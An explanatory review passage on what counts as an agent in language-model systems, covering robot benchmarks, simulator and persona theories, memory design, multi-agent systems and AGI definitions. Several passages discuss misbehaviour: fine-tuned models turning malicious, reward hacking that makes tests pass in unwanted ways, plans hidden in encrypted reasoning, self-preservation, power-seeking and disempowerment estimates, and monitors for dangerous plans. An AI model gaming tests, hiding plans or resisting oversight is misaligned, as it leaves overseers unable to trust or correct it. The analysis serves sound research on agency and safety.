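In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

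GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none of them ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, ranks language models first and second on its index, ahead of every system designed for robots. It also notes that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are unsolved.

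These results count against Birhane and McGann's claim that language models cannot be used to navigate the real world because their text has no reliable relationship to it. A model that receives new camera images after each action can check its output against its surroundings. Acting through text still limits performance, however. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that the model did worse when it had to specify joint angles than when it could specify where the robot's hand should go, which is closer to how people describe movement.

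Speed is a more serious limit. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot requires about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested could give one every few seconds. They paused the simulation between commands to test the models without this limit. In the real world, conditions keep changing while a model computes, so an observation may be out of date by the time the model acts on it. Robot designers can avoid part of this problem by having the language model decide where the robot should go while a faster program keeps it upright.

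## Which thing is the agent: the model, the character or the whole system

When a language model decides where a robot should walk and a faster program keeps it upright, "the agent" could mean the model, the robot with all its software, or something in between. The coding agent from the first section is just as ambiguous. Someone who asks whether it is an agent may have any of these in mind:

- **The weights**, the fixed numbers that every user of the model shares.
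- **One conversation**, meaning the weights together with a single growing prompt.
- **The character** that the text portrays, such as a helpful assistant with a name and a manner.
- **The whole system**, including the scaffold, tools and stored memory.

Some disagreements about whether language models are agents come from people choosing different items on this list.

### The model as a simulator

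*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a language model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a student does in an exam, but we attribute a wrong answer to the student rather than to physics, because the same laws also produce another student's correct answer. The essay likewise distinguishes the model, which it calls a "simulator", from the people and things that appear in the model's text, which it calls "simulacra". Simulacra can be agents, and several with conflicting goals can appear in one scene, but the model has no goal that depends on which of them succeeds. They disappear when the scene changes.

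One could instead describe the model as an agent whose only goal is to predict text well. janus replies that such an agent should try to make its text easier to predict and to resist being switched off. Training gives a model no reason to do either, because the model only has to predict the next token of a document that already exists, so nothing it writes has consequences that training could reward.

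A small experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows how a model can represent agents without being one. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small language model on them without labeling who wrote each article.

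Thirty-one percent of the articles the model then produced were consistent with a type A author, 33 percent with type B, and 36 percent only with type O. The model had learned to infer the type of author during each article. A simple classifier could identify the type with 98 percent accuracy from the model's internal state at an article's fifth token. When Andreas started the model in the average internal state for type A articles, it produced type A statements 89 percent of the time.

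Andreas concludes that the model as a whole is not an agent, because it contradicts itself from one article to the next. Only the authors it represents have coherent beliefs. Real text is much messier than lists of statements, but Andreas cites a similar result for a model that other researchers trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was positive, and fixing its value made the model write praise or complaints. However, a favourable attitude to a product is much less than a goal that guides many actions.

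### Role-play without a player

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates a similar view with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. At the end, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it never picked one at the start.

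They think the chatbot's character is like that object. At each point the conversation is compatible with many characters, and each new sentence rules some of them out. They see no true self behind the characters, so it is "role-play all the way down". The chatbot acts, but not on its own behalf, and the underlying simulator has no agency at all.

Whether a chatbot commits to an object depends on how someone runs the model. Shanahan and colleagues note that it could commit by recording the object in a hidden monologue. An agent that reasons before it answers can do this, as long as its scaffold carries the hidden reasoning forward. They also admit that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look unimportant once a system can send email or move money, since a chatbot that is only playing a swindler can still cause someone to lose their savings.

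### The assistant as a selected persona

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), extends this account to models trained further after pretraining. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, which the researchers call the Assistant. In this account, any beliefs and goals belong to the Assistant, much as a character's goals belong to the character and not to the novel.

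Part of their evidence comes from models that developers trained to write insecure code. These models also began to express a desire to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with code. When the training prompts asked for insecure code, this broader change did not occur, even though the code was the same. A coding habit alone would not easily explain these results, but they make sense if each example is evidence about the kind of character who would write it. Secretly inserting a flaw suggests malice, while inserting one on request suggests obedience.

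Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant is the only source of agency in the system. They describe several possibilities:

- On the operating-system view, the network is a neutral engine that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own.
- On the router view, a simple mechanism switches between personas. If it always switched to whichever one kept the user talking, the system would pursue engagement even if none of the personas cared about it.
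- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask.

In one experiment, a user promises to flip a coin and give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant probability problem if it lands heads, or ask for help poisoning a water supply if it lands tails. The text stops just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. With this prompt, it wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The same bias towards the preferred task appeared across 50 versions of the prompt, including versions with heads and tails swapped. Before its later training, the model usually gave both results about equal probability.

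The Assistant's preferences therefore affect text outside the Assistant's own lines, which is hard to reconcile with a strict operating-system view. Another observation counts against the shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. If the model contained a hidden agent with steady goals, those goals should be more evident when the model isn't playing the Assistant. Marks and colleagues do not think either result settles the matter.

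### What reinforcement learning on long tasks changes

Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning much more on tasks with many steps. The model writes commands, a scaffold runs them, and training strengthens whatever led to a good result, such as a program that passes its tests. The premise janus relied on therefore no longer holds, because a model's own output now has consequences that affect its training.

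The simulator view was never meant to apply unchanged to models trained with reinforcement learning. *Simulators* lists agents as the default product of such training. Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to models that had not yet gone through it, and warned that the distinction between simulator and character might start to break down afterwards.

It is uncertain how much of a language model's agency belongs to the character it plays. Marks and colleagues point out that networks starting from random weights have learned to play Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone. Those networks had no characters to draw on, so agency can develop without a persona. But a language model already has a flexible ability to simulate people who pursue goals, and training will probably adapt that ability before it builds a new one.

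Experiments on how much later training adds have had mixed results. Some models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their original data, while small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues' impression, which is not based on measurement, is that the persona account did not become worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, although later training grew substantially that year. They expect the account to be less reliable if developers train models for work unlike anything people do, such as directly operating hundreds of factories at once.

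Reinforcement learning thus makes it more plausible that the weights encode a goal-directed policy of their own, although they still do nothing until software runs them.

### Agency in the whole assembly

A corporation can pursue a goal that none of its parts pursues alone. Kenton and colleagues analyse an artificial example, the actor-critic system. The critic estimates how much reward each possible action would bring, and its only aim is to be accurate. The actor picks the action with the highest estimate, and its only aim is to follow the critic. Someone who counted only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence its reward. Grouped together, the two parts form one agent that seeks reward.

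A language-model agent has a similar division of labour, since the model proposes actions and the scaffold decides which ones to carry out. Some philosophers also include the user in the system. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier describes an agent as something that things can be "up to". ChatGPT produces a meaningful text only when a person supplies a suitable prompt and checks the answer, so van Lier treats the language model as a dependent part of a collaborative agent that also includes the person. This account fits a short exchange with a chatbot better than it fits a coding agent that works for hours on a single request, although the programmer still chooses the coding agent's goal.

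A year later, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, proposed a threshold for agency that does not require life or consciousness. An agent's actions and the goals it forms must depend on its past, its environment and a repertoire of abilities that experience can enlarge. Its actions must in turn change all three. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that the language models of the time were not agents, but thought that adding modules for using tools and a memory like that of Generative Agents, the simulated town described earlier, might produce one.

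Current scaffolds provide much of what they asked for. An agent that saves what it learns and writes its own skills has a past and a growing set of abilities. It is less clear that its goals come from its past, because a user normally sets them.

Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that current reasoning models are "emergent agents" because they respond to reasons to some degree and act to preserve themselves. On this view, full agency would also require continuity over time and a stable personality. Different candidates for the agent meet different conditions. The weights may respond to reasons, but in most present systems the scaffold supplies the continuity.

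Self-preservation raises the same problem, because it is unclear what the agent would be preserving. Shanahan and colleagues list four things that a threatened chatbot character might try to save: the hardware, the process that runs all current conversations, its own conversation, or a saved copy of that conversation's state. Evidence that a system resists a threat is not enough to show which of these it treats as itself.

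### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues proposed testing whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. The test gives a different answer for each candidate. Suppose the coding agent often uses a command called `archive` to move old files to a backup folder, and an engineer then changes the command to delete them instead.

| Candidate | What would change its behaviour | How soon | Passes the test? |
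|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | Nothing, because they are fixed | Never | No |
| Weights and the training process | Lower rewards when files disappear | Weeks or months | Yes |
| One conversation | An error report, or a message describing the change | The next call | Yes, if the model uses the information |
| Character | Text that tells the character about the change | The next passage | Only if the text portrays someone who would respond |
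| Whole system with memory | A saved note that reaches later conversations | Hours or days | Yes, if the scaffold retrieves the note |

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a frozen policy is generally not an agent, but a language model complicates this verdict because its fixed weights take a long history as input. Early in a conversation, the model responds to a full disk by running `archive`. After seeing files disappear, it responds differently. It is correct to say that the policy has changed if "policy" means the rule that links the latest observation to an action, and equally correct to say that it has stayed the same if "policy" means the rule that links the entire history to an action, since that rule is now applied to a longer history.

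The mouse in Kenton and colleagues' example has the same feature. They suppose that it enters the grid many times and adapts between visits, and they measure its policy only after it has finished learning. An experimenter therefore has to decide what counts as one visit, which for a language-model agent could be a single command, a conversation or a whole training run.

### Why the answer may depend on the observer

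Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such choices are unavoidable. They start with a version of the enactive definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to them. They argue that checking for any of these properties first requires a choice that the system itself does not determine, and they call the set of these choices a reference frame.

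The physicist Niels Bohr illustrated the boundary problem with a person using a stick, which can count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on the activity. For a learning program built on a neural network, the boundary could include the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. In a language-model agent, whether the boundary includes the random number generator affects the earlier argument about sampling. The agent acts at random if the generator is inside the boundary. Otherwise, it outputs a list of probabilities, and the randomness belongs to the environment.

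Whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on which causes an observer includes in the analysis, as Kenton and colleagues accept for their own method. Behaviour alone does not determine a system's goal, because a reward that is always zero makes every action equally good and so is consistent with any behaviour. An observer needs another principle to prefer a more informative goal. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes the observer counts, as the `archive` example showed.

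Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument. They have not defined reference frames mathematically or proved that agency depends on them. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, which goes too far if it means that no choice is better than another. Once an observer has fixed a frame, whether the system adapts is a matter of fact, and some frames let the observer predict its behaviour much better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as one way to choose a frame, which would bring their view close to Dennett's.

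Barandiaran and colleagues would dispute the conclusion about boundaries, because their definition requires an agent to draw its own. A bacterium's membrane is not arbitrary just because someone could draw other lines around the bacterium. This reply does not help with language-model agents, because people maintain the separation between model, scaffold and files.

### Embedded agency

Theorists of ideal agents had already faced this problem. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game, which he can see and affect only through the screen and controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed channels for input and output, is smaller than her world, can alter herself, and is made of the same material as everything around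 her.

AIXI resembles Alexei, while every real agent resembles Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like AIXI "dualistic" and show that familiar methods fail for embedded ones. One method evaluates an action $A$ by the probability of an outcome $B$ given that action:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}$$

Suppose Emmy can take either $5 or $10 and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the $10. The probability that she takes the $5 is then 0, so the formula gives 0/0 instead of a prediction of what would happen if she did. Alexei avoids this problem because his own choice is not one of the facts he has to predict.

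If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, each might reason as though its choice determines what both will do, or as though it controls only itself, depending on where it draws the boundary around "itself". AIXI has an equivalent problem because it cannot consider an environment that contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that AIXI's performance guarantees do not apply in such an environment, because they assume that the true environment is one AIXI considers.

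Some of these puzzles come up routinely with coding agents. An agent's instructions, notes and saved skills may be files on the computer it is working on, so it can change itself with the same kinds of commands it uses to change the project. Other copies of it may be editing the same folder, and it may hand part of its task to a subordinate agent. Demski and Garrabrant warn that an agent trying to save the world might create a part that only tries to make money, and the two could then come into conflict. An observer who had counted the whole system as one agent would then have to consider whether it had become two.

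### Two conversations that share a memory

Suppose a company runs a coding agent for two programmers, Ana and Ben. In one conversation it is speeding up a billing program for Ana, and in another it is rewriting a manual for Ben. Both conversations use the same weights, and both can read and add to the same store of notes. The number of agents depends on whether we count the model, the character or the whole system as the agent.

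| View | Number of agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | None in the weights, at least two in the text | Each conversation portrays its own character |
| Role-play | No definite number | Each conversation is compatible with many characters |
| Persona | One character in two performances | Both conversations portray the Assistant |
| Collaborative agent | Two, with shared parts | Ana and her conversation, and Ben and his |
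| System, with a boundary around each conversation | Two | The notes belong to the environment of both |
| System, with a boundary around everything | One | The notes are its memory, and the conversations are its parts |

The persona view's answer is odd only if one expects a character to be in one place. When two theatres stage *Hamlet* on the same evening, there is one role but two performances. For most practical purposes the performances matter more, because Ana's conversation can finish while Ben's continues.

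The method of Kenton and colleagues would group the decisions by goal. Ana and Ben want different things, so it would identify two agents. If both conversations were directed at exactly the same outcome, it would merge them into one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a defect, because the method would also merge a person with a robot that shares the person's goal.

A better way to count the systems is to change the `archive` command and see which parts adapt together. Ana's conversation runs the command, finds the files missing, and saves a warning in the shared store. Ben's conversation has not read the store since then, so it keeps using the command. Over these few minutes there are two systems, each adapting only to what has reached its own prompt. Later, Ben's scaffold retrieves the warning, and his conversation stops using `archive` although it has never lost a file. Over several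 days, the two conversations and the store adapt as a single system, much as two branches of a firm do when they exchange reports.

The shared weights make the two conversations alike but do not join them in this way, because nothing learned in one reaches the other through the weights. If an ambiguous instruction is misread in Ana's conversation, it would probably be misread in Ben's too, but a correction in one has no effect on the other until a person or the software records it in the store.

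## Consequences for the design of agents

Ben's conversation stopped using `archive` only because someone had given the two conversations a shared store of notes. Many of the differences between language-model agents and classical agents result from similar decisions about what information an agent keeps and who can read or change it.

### Where to keep plans and commitments

*Agentic AI Frameworks* (Derouiche, Brahmi and Mazeni, 2025) compared the memory features of eleven software frameworks for building agents. Nine kept the context of the current session, but only six kept anything for later sessions. Developers who want an agent to remember its commitments between sessions may therefore have to add that memory themselves.

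One option is a structured file. If a programmer tells a coding agent never to rename functions that other programs use, the file could record the rule, who set it and who may cancel it. The programmer can read and correct the entry, the scaffold can put it back into the prompt after compaction, and another company's model can use the same file. But someone has to design the fields, the agent uses tokens to keep them up to date, and anything that fits no field is lost.

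The other option is to let the provider retain the model's hidden reasoning. This keeps details that nobody thought to create a field for, and it may be part of the reason GPT-6 Astra did so much better on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider scaffold. However, Codex users cannot read its encrypted reasoning, so they cannot check whether a commitment has survived compaction.

A developer can use both, keeping commitments in the file and leaving day-to-day reasoning to the provider. The agent might still act on hidden reasoning that contradicts the file, so the scaffold should check the agent's actions against the file. In this example, the scaffold could reject any edit that renames a protected function.

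### What must stay the same

In their benchmark of agent identity, Zhao and Zhao use an "identity contract" to specify what should persist. It covers the agent's name and core properties, origins, mission, values and their order of priority, working habits, and the rules for changing any of these. The contract is separate from the agent's memories, which the agent may revise freely, and from the model, scaffold and computer, which developers may replace.

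A long contract takes up space in every prompt and rules out changes that might be useful. A coding agent's contract may only need to specify whom the agent works for, which folders it may edit and whose instructions take priority.

Zhao and Zhao propose testing whether an agent survives a change of model by giving it the same questions and decisions before and after the change. They have not yet run this test. Because sampling varies the answers, a developer would need several runs with each model to tell a real difference from chance.

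Three GPT-5.6 models were tested on whether they handle changes to the contract properly, by accepting updates marked as coming from the system, refusing those from ordinary users, and returning to the old version when told to. They scored between 62 and 89 percent on one set of profiles and between 52 and 73 percent on another, with GPT-6 Astra as the judge. Those scores are too low to trust an agent to guard its own contract. It would be safer for the scaffold to check who is requesting a change and block unauthorised ones before they reach the file.

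A contract describes what an agent should be like, but two running copies of it can share the same contract. To find out which copy deleted a file, an investigator needs an identifier for each copy, linked to its operator and to the versions of its model and contract. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* lists identification and authentication among the things agent governance must provide, and cites Alan Chan's work on infrastructure for agents. Derouiche and colleagues describe the Agent Network Protocol, which already supports decentralised identifiers for agents.

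Agent identifiers make it easier to assign responsibility, but they also create records of what people ask agents to do. An operator can still replace the model behind an identifier, although recording the model version makes the replacement visible.

### Goals in text or in training

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, that agents with goals written in ordinary language are safer than agents that learn their goals from a reward. They give three reasons:

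- **People often reward the wrong thing.** Researchers who wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the brick over. A language agent can simply receive the instruction to put red on blue, and its model knows that flipping the brick does not count.
- **Agents can mistake a means for an end.** An agent that learned to open chests where keys were scarce went on collecting keys for their own sake where they were plentiful. A language agent can understand that spare keys are useless.
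- **People can read the goals and plans.** These are sentences in a file, so a person or a simpler program can spot a dangerous plan and stop it.

To show what this might mean for the risk of losing control of AGI, they start from estimates by Joe Carlsmith. Given that someone builds AGI, Carlsmith put a probability of 0.4 on safe systems being much harder to build than equally capable unsafe ones. If so, he put 0.65 on some systems seeking power, then 0.4 on this permanently disempowering humanity, and 0.95 on that being an existential catastrophe:

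$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.10$$

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language agents greatly reduce the first and third numbers and moderately reduce the second. Dividing them by ten, ten and two gives

$$0.04 \times 0.325 \times 0.04 \times 0.95 \approx 0.0005$$

or 0.05 percent. With milder reductions of a half, a half and a quarter, the result is 1.9 percent. The two answers differ by a factor of almost 40, and the reductions are judgments with no measurements behind them.

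The main objection is that training can leave a model with goals that do not appear in the text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the model inside a language agent has no information indicating that its output controls an agent, or how that agent works. Its weights also stay fixed while the agent runs, so the model could pursue a long-term plan only by writing the plan into the agent's memory, where people would see it.

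That reply suited the simulated town of Generative Agents, which ran on GPT-3.5, but it does not fit current coding agents. Codex's prompt describes the model's tools and permissions, which makes it plain that the output will run commands. A plan could also persist in Codex's encrypted reasoning, where users cannot read it. Developers now use reinforcement learning on long tasks, which brings back the problem of rewarding the wrong thing. If training rewards a model whenever the tests pass, the model may learn to make them pass in ways no programmer would want, whatever the request says.

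The paper itself contains an example of the problem. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to answer harmless questions helpfully, also explained how to steal without getting caught. The written goal is therefore only one influence on what a language agent does. Readable goals still give a monitor something to check, so they probably reduce the risk, but there is no good evidence that they reduce it as much as even the milder calculation assumes.

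Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest two further safeguards. An older model would grade every plan for danger, and the agent would act only when, say, ten copies of the model recommended the same plan. The second safeguard would catch random errors, but copies with the same weights would share any goal that training had left in them.

Training goals into the weights has advantages too. Text in a file that an agent opens can compete with a goal in the prompt, but it cannot change the weights. Trained limits can also help when the danger comes from the user. Kirk-Giannini responds to Yum's objection that making AI systems easier to align also makes them more useful to people who want to cause harm.

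Trained goals are hard to inspect and slow to change. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes using the model's internal representations to measure properties such as how rigid an agent's preferences are and how persistent its goals are, and setting legal ceilings on them. Until such measurements are reliable, it makes sense to specify tasks in text, because tasks change daily, and to back up the most important limits with both training and permissions that the scaffold enforces.

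### Groups of agents

Developers often split a task among several language-model agents and call the result a multi-agent system. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) argues that most such systems ignore what researchers have learned about multi-agent systems since the 1980s, and identifies four things they lack.

The first is social behaviour. Developers train most models individually to answer users, then assign them roles such as "critic" or "manager" in a prompt. Many of the resulting groups do little more than take a majority vote. La Malfa and colleagues cite a survey that traced 37 percent of failures in these systems to poor coordination or conflicting aims among the agents.

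The second is an environment that other kinds of agent could share. In most of the roughly 110 papers classified, the environment consisted of text, which suits language models but not a conventional planning program or a robot. Agents that rely on free text can also lose track of their roles. In CAMEL, a well-known system, two models sometimes swapped roles or exchanged messages endlessly.

The third is proper coordination, including the ability of agents to act without waiting for each other. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents both open the same settings file. Ana's agent saves a change, and then Ben's agent saves its own version and erases hers. Programmers have long used locks and version checks to prevent this, but a system designed for agents that take turns will not include them. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 papers on agents acting independently in time, in a field with more than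 1,400.

Ambiguous messages also make coordination harder. "A car is coming" could be a remark or a warning. Older agent languages such as KQML, from the early 1990s, avoided this by labelling each message with its purpose, such as "ask" or "tell". La Malfa and colleagues recommend structured messages for routine exchanges and natural language for unusual ones.

The fourth is measurement. Many papers report "emergent" behaviour, meaning behaviour that a group shows but its members individually do not. Of more than 60 such papers, only a few defined a way to measure it.

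Shared standards have since improved. Michael Wooldridge, a co-author of the critique, said in a 2026 lecture, *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, that MCP, which connects models to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other, were rapidly gaining traction. He also described Google DeepMind's co-Scientist as a system built just as the field had envisaged decades ago. Sander, Gidey and colleagues compare nine current protocols in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026). They doubt that any one protocol can be versatile, efficient and easy to adopt all at once, and expect several to work together in layers. Standards do not supply the missing social training, however, and *LLM-enabled Social Agents* (2026) still finds that designers often put efficiency ahead of social considerations.

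A developer should also ask whether a task needs a group of agents. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, compare dividing work among model calls to dividing a program into subroutines. Dividing the work this way can make a system faster or easier to maintain, but it does not give the parts different motives.

In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and group structure with the same tools and computing budget. The best predictor of whether a group would help was how well a single agent did alone. Above a certain level of single-agent performance, extra agents were unlikely to improve the result, and this rule correctly predicted the effect in 94 percent of further tests on two software benchmarks. Keeping tools and budget equal matters because, as van Duijn and colleagues point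 out, beating a single model query does not show that a group has collective intelligence. The group may only have used more computation.

These results apply when one developer could assign the whole task to a single agent. When a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's, merging the two would leave neither party with its own representative, so the older research on negotiation and communication becomes much more relevant.

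### Grades instead of a yes-or-no label

In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (August 2025), Bent proposed grading systems on how agent-like they are. To qualify, a system must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep an updated record of its surroundings between interactions. Systems that qualify then receive a rating of threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions.

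Codex, as OpenAI's engineers describe it, meets the minimum requirements. Its ratings would be roughly as follows.

| Dimension | Rating for Codex | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction with the environment | Intermediate to advanced | It combines commands freely, but mostly works within a computer's files |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Intermediate | It can fix one fault while avoiding others, but the user sets the task |
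| Coherence over time | Intermediate | It carries its history forward and compacts it; later sessions depend on stored memory |
| Learning and adaptation | Threshold | It uses what it discovers during a task, but its weights stay fixed |
| Autonomy | Intermediate | It recovers from many errors, but only within its permissions |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Bent puts a personal assistant that remembers its user's preferences at the threshold level for learning, which suggests the same rating for Codex. But GPT-6 Astra mastered unfamiliar games without changes to its weights, so someone could reasonably rate an agent built on it higher. Bent describes the levels only qualitatively and leaves exact measurement to future benchmarks.

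The proposal also keeps a yes-or-no test in its minimum requirements. The thermostat from the earlier comparison fails because it does not plan, and the chess program fails because it starts over every turn. A robot vacuum cleaner that stores a map passes. Anyone who thought the chess program was an agent would still disagree with its exclusion.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile the Go program AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and Waymo's self-driving cars on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. A version of the framework appeared in *Nature* in August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*. On these dimensions, Codex can do a great deal to a computer but nothing directly to the physical world. It can break a complicated request into steps, and its range is wide for software but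 narrower than its underlying model's.

These profiles are meant to match oversight to the system. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* warns that a single standard for all agents would burden harmless ones and leave dangerous gaps in the oversight of others. But a profile describes only one configuration, which a developer can change. As *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out, even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. If a company turned off approval requests in Codex, its autonomy would rise even though the model and tools stayed the same, so a regulator would need a new profile.

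### Testing the trade-off between stability and versatility

If Perrier and Bennett are right that making an agent more versatile makes its identity less stable, developers have to decide how much of each quality they want. A researcher could test the claim by building many agents from the same model, each with a different scaffold but the same amount of computation, and measuring how many kinds of task each agent handles and how reliably it keeps its commitments.

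Suppose one design handles 60 kinds of task and keeps 90 percent of its commitments, while another handles 80 kinds and keeps 80 percent. These results don't establish a trade-off between range and stability, because if a third design handles 80 kinds and keeps 95 percent, the first two were just badly designed. The conjecture would gain support if, after a thorough search, every further gain in range reduced stability, and if the same happened with other models. It would lose support if developers kept finding changes that improved both.

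Nobody has run this experiment, and the existing evidence is mixed. Repeating the agent Paul's description in every turn stabilised its identity with no obvious loss of ability, and the provider scaffold gave GPT-6 Astra more continuity and higher scores. But GPT-5.4 chose less consistently than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. None of these studies measured both range and stability.

The result would also depend on what counts as identity. Perrier and Bennett define an agent's identity as the set of attributes that stay within a chosen distance of their original values over a chosen period. If a developer needs only three commitments to stay fixed, the agent can vary its methods, tone and plans without making its identity less stable. If its personality must also stay fixed, as it might for a companion chatbot, a trade-off is more likely.

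Range has little value for some work. Benthall and Clark expect that once a company has good tests for a well-defined task, it can often replace the language model with a smaller, simpler one that is easier to understand. A company that processes one type of insurance claim could gain stability this way without losing anything it needs. The developers of a coding agent cannot do the same, because they do not know what programmers will ask for next.

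## Consequences for the definition of general intelligence

A coding agent needs a wide range because its developers cannot list its tasks in advance. Range also distinguishes general intelligence from narrow skill. But for a language-model agent, a definition must also settle which parts to test, whether the agent must keep what it learns, whether it must choose its own goals, and whether it must be a single agent. These choices affect whether GPT-6 Astra, the model that led two executives to announce the arrival of AGI in September 2026, counts as AGI.

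### Testing the whole system

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the complete system, including its instructions, its built-in tools and any other AI systems it can call. Companies often do not disclose how their products work internally, and the parts may be hard to separate. A score for the model alone would also be a poor guide to how the product performs in use. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain, too, consists of connected systems with different functions.

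Burnell and colleagues concede that a better scaffold makes a model seem more intelligent, as a calculator does for a person. Psychologists usually restrict tools so that each test measures one ability. Burnell and colleagues say researchers should at least give human participants the same tools as the AI system.

That remedy is harder to apply when the system makes its own tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program for finding routes, then one for combat and one for moving patrols, and it used another to check its predictions against what it observed. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human players could not run code. But building a calculator during an exam is better evidence of intelligence than being handed one. A definition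 can allow for this by counting the tools a system receives as part of its prior knowledge and crediting it for the tools it builds.

A scaffold can also hide a model's ability. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that some instructions OpenAI wrote to show earlier models how to work now make Astra perform worse. He compares scaffolding to training wheels, which hold back a rider who no longer needs them.

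It therefore helps to separate claims about a product from claims about a model. Let $S(m,h)$ be the score of model $m$ with scaffold $h$. A claim about a product concerns the scaffold that customers receive. A claim about what the model can do concerns its best score,

$$S^*(m) = \max_{h \in H} S(m,h)$$

where $H$ is the set of scaffolds that contain no knowledge of the test. Nobody can try every scaffold, so testing gives only a lower limit on $S^*$. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's limit is at least 99.9 percent, its score with the provider scaffold. If an AGI must manage with the standard scaffold, as ARC Prize expects, the relevant score is 62.7 percent.

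### Learning after release

Many current systems learn only during training or within a single context. Burnell and colleagues think that robust, adaptive behaviour requires a system to keep acquiring skills and retain them. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, took a similar view before Astra's release. The Decoder reports that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but thought they still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

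A definition can require a system to retain what it learns without specifying how. Suppose an accountant and an agent both discover on Monday that one client writes the month before the day. On Friday, after a lot of other work, they receive another invoice from the same client. If the agent finds the note it made on Monday and reads the date correctly, it has done what the job requires, even though Hendrycks and colleagues would regard the note as a substitute for memory. The task is harder after six months, when the agent has thousands of notes and some are out of date. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are far too short to test this.

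Some kinds of intelligence may not require retention. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, David Duffy compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and argues that such deficits do not rule out general intelligence. His argument is reasonable if "general intelligence" means the ability to reason, but less convincing if it means the ability to replace a worker, because most jobs depend on knowledge that builds up over months.

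### Who chooses the goals

OpenAI's charter requires an AGI to be "highly autonomous". Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks disagree with such requirements in a February 2026 comment in *Nature*. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked, and conclude that intelligence does not require autonomy. Will Conner, another participant in the Daily Nous discussion, found this conclusion hasty. Conner thinks it plausible that general intelligence requires a system to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively.

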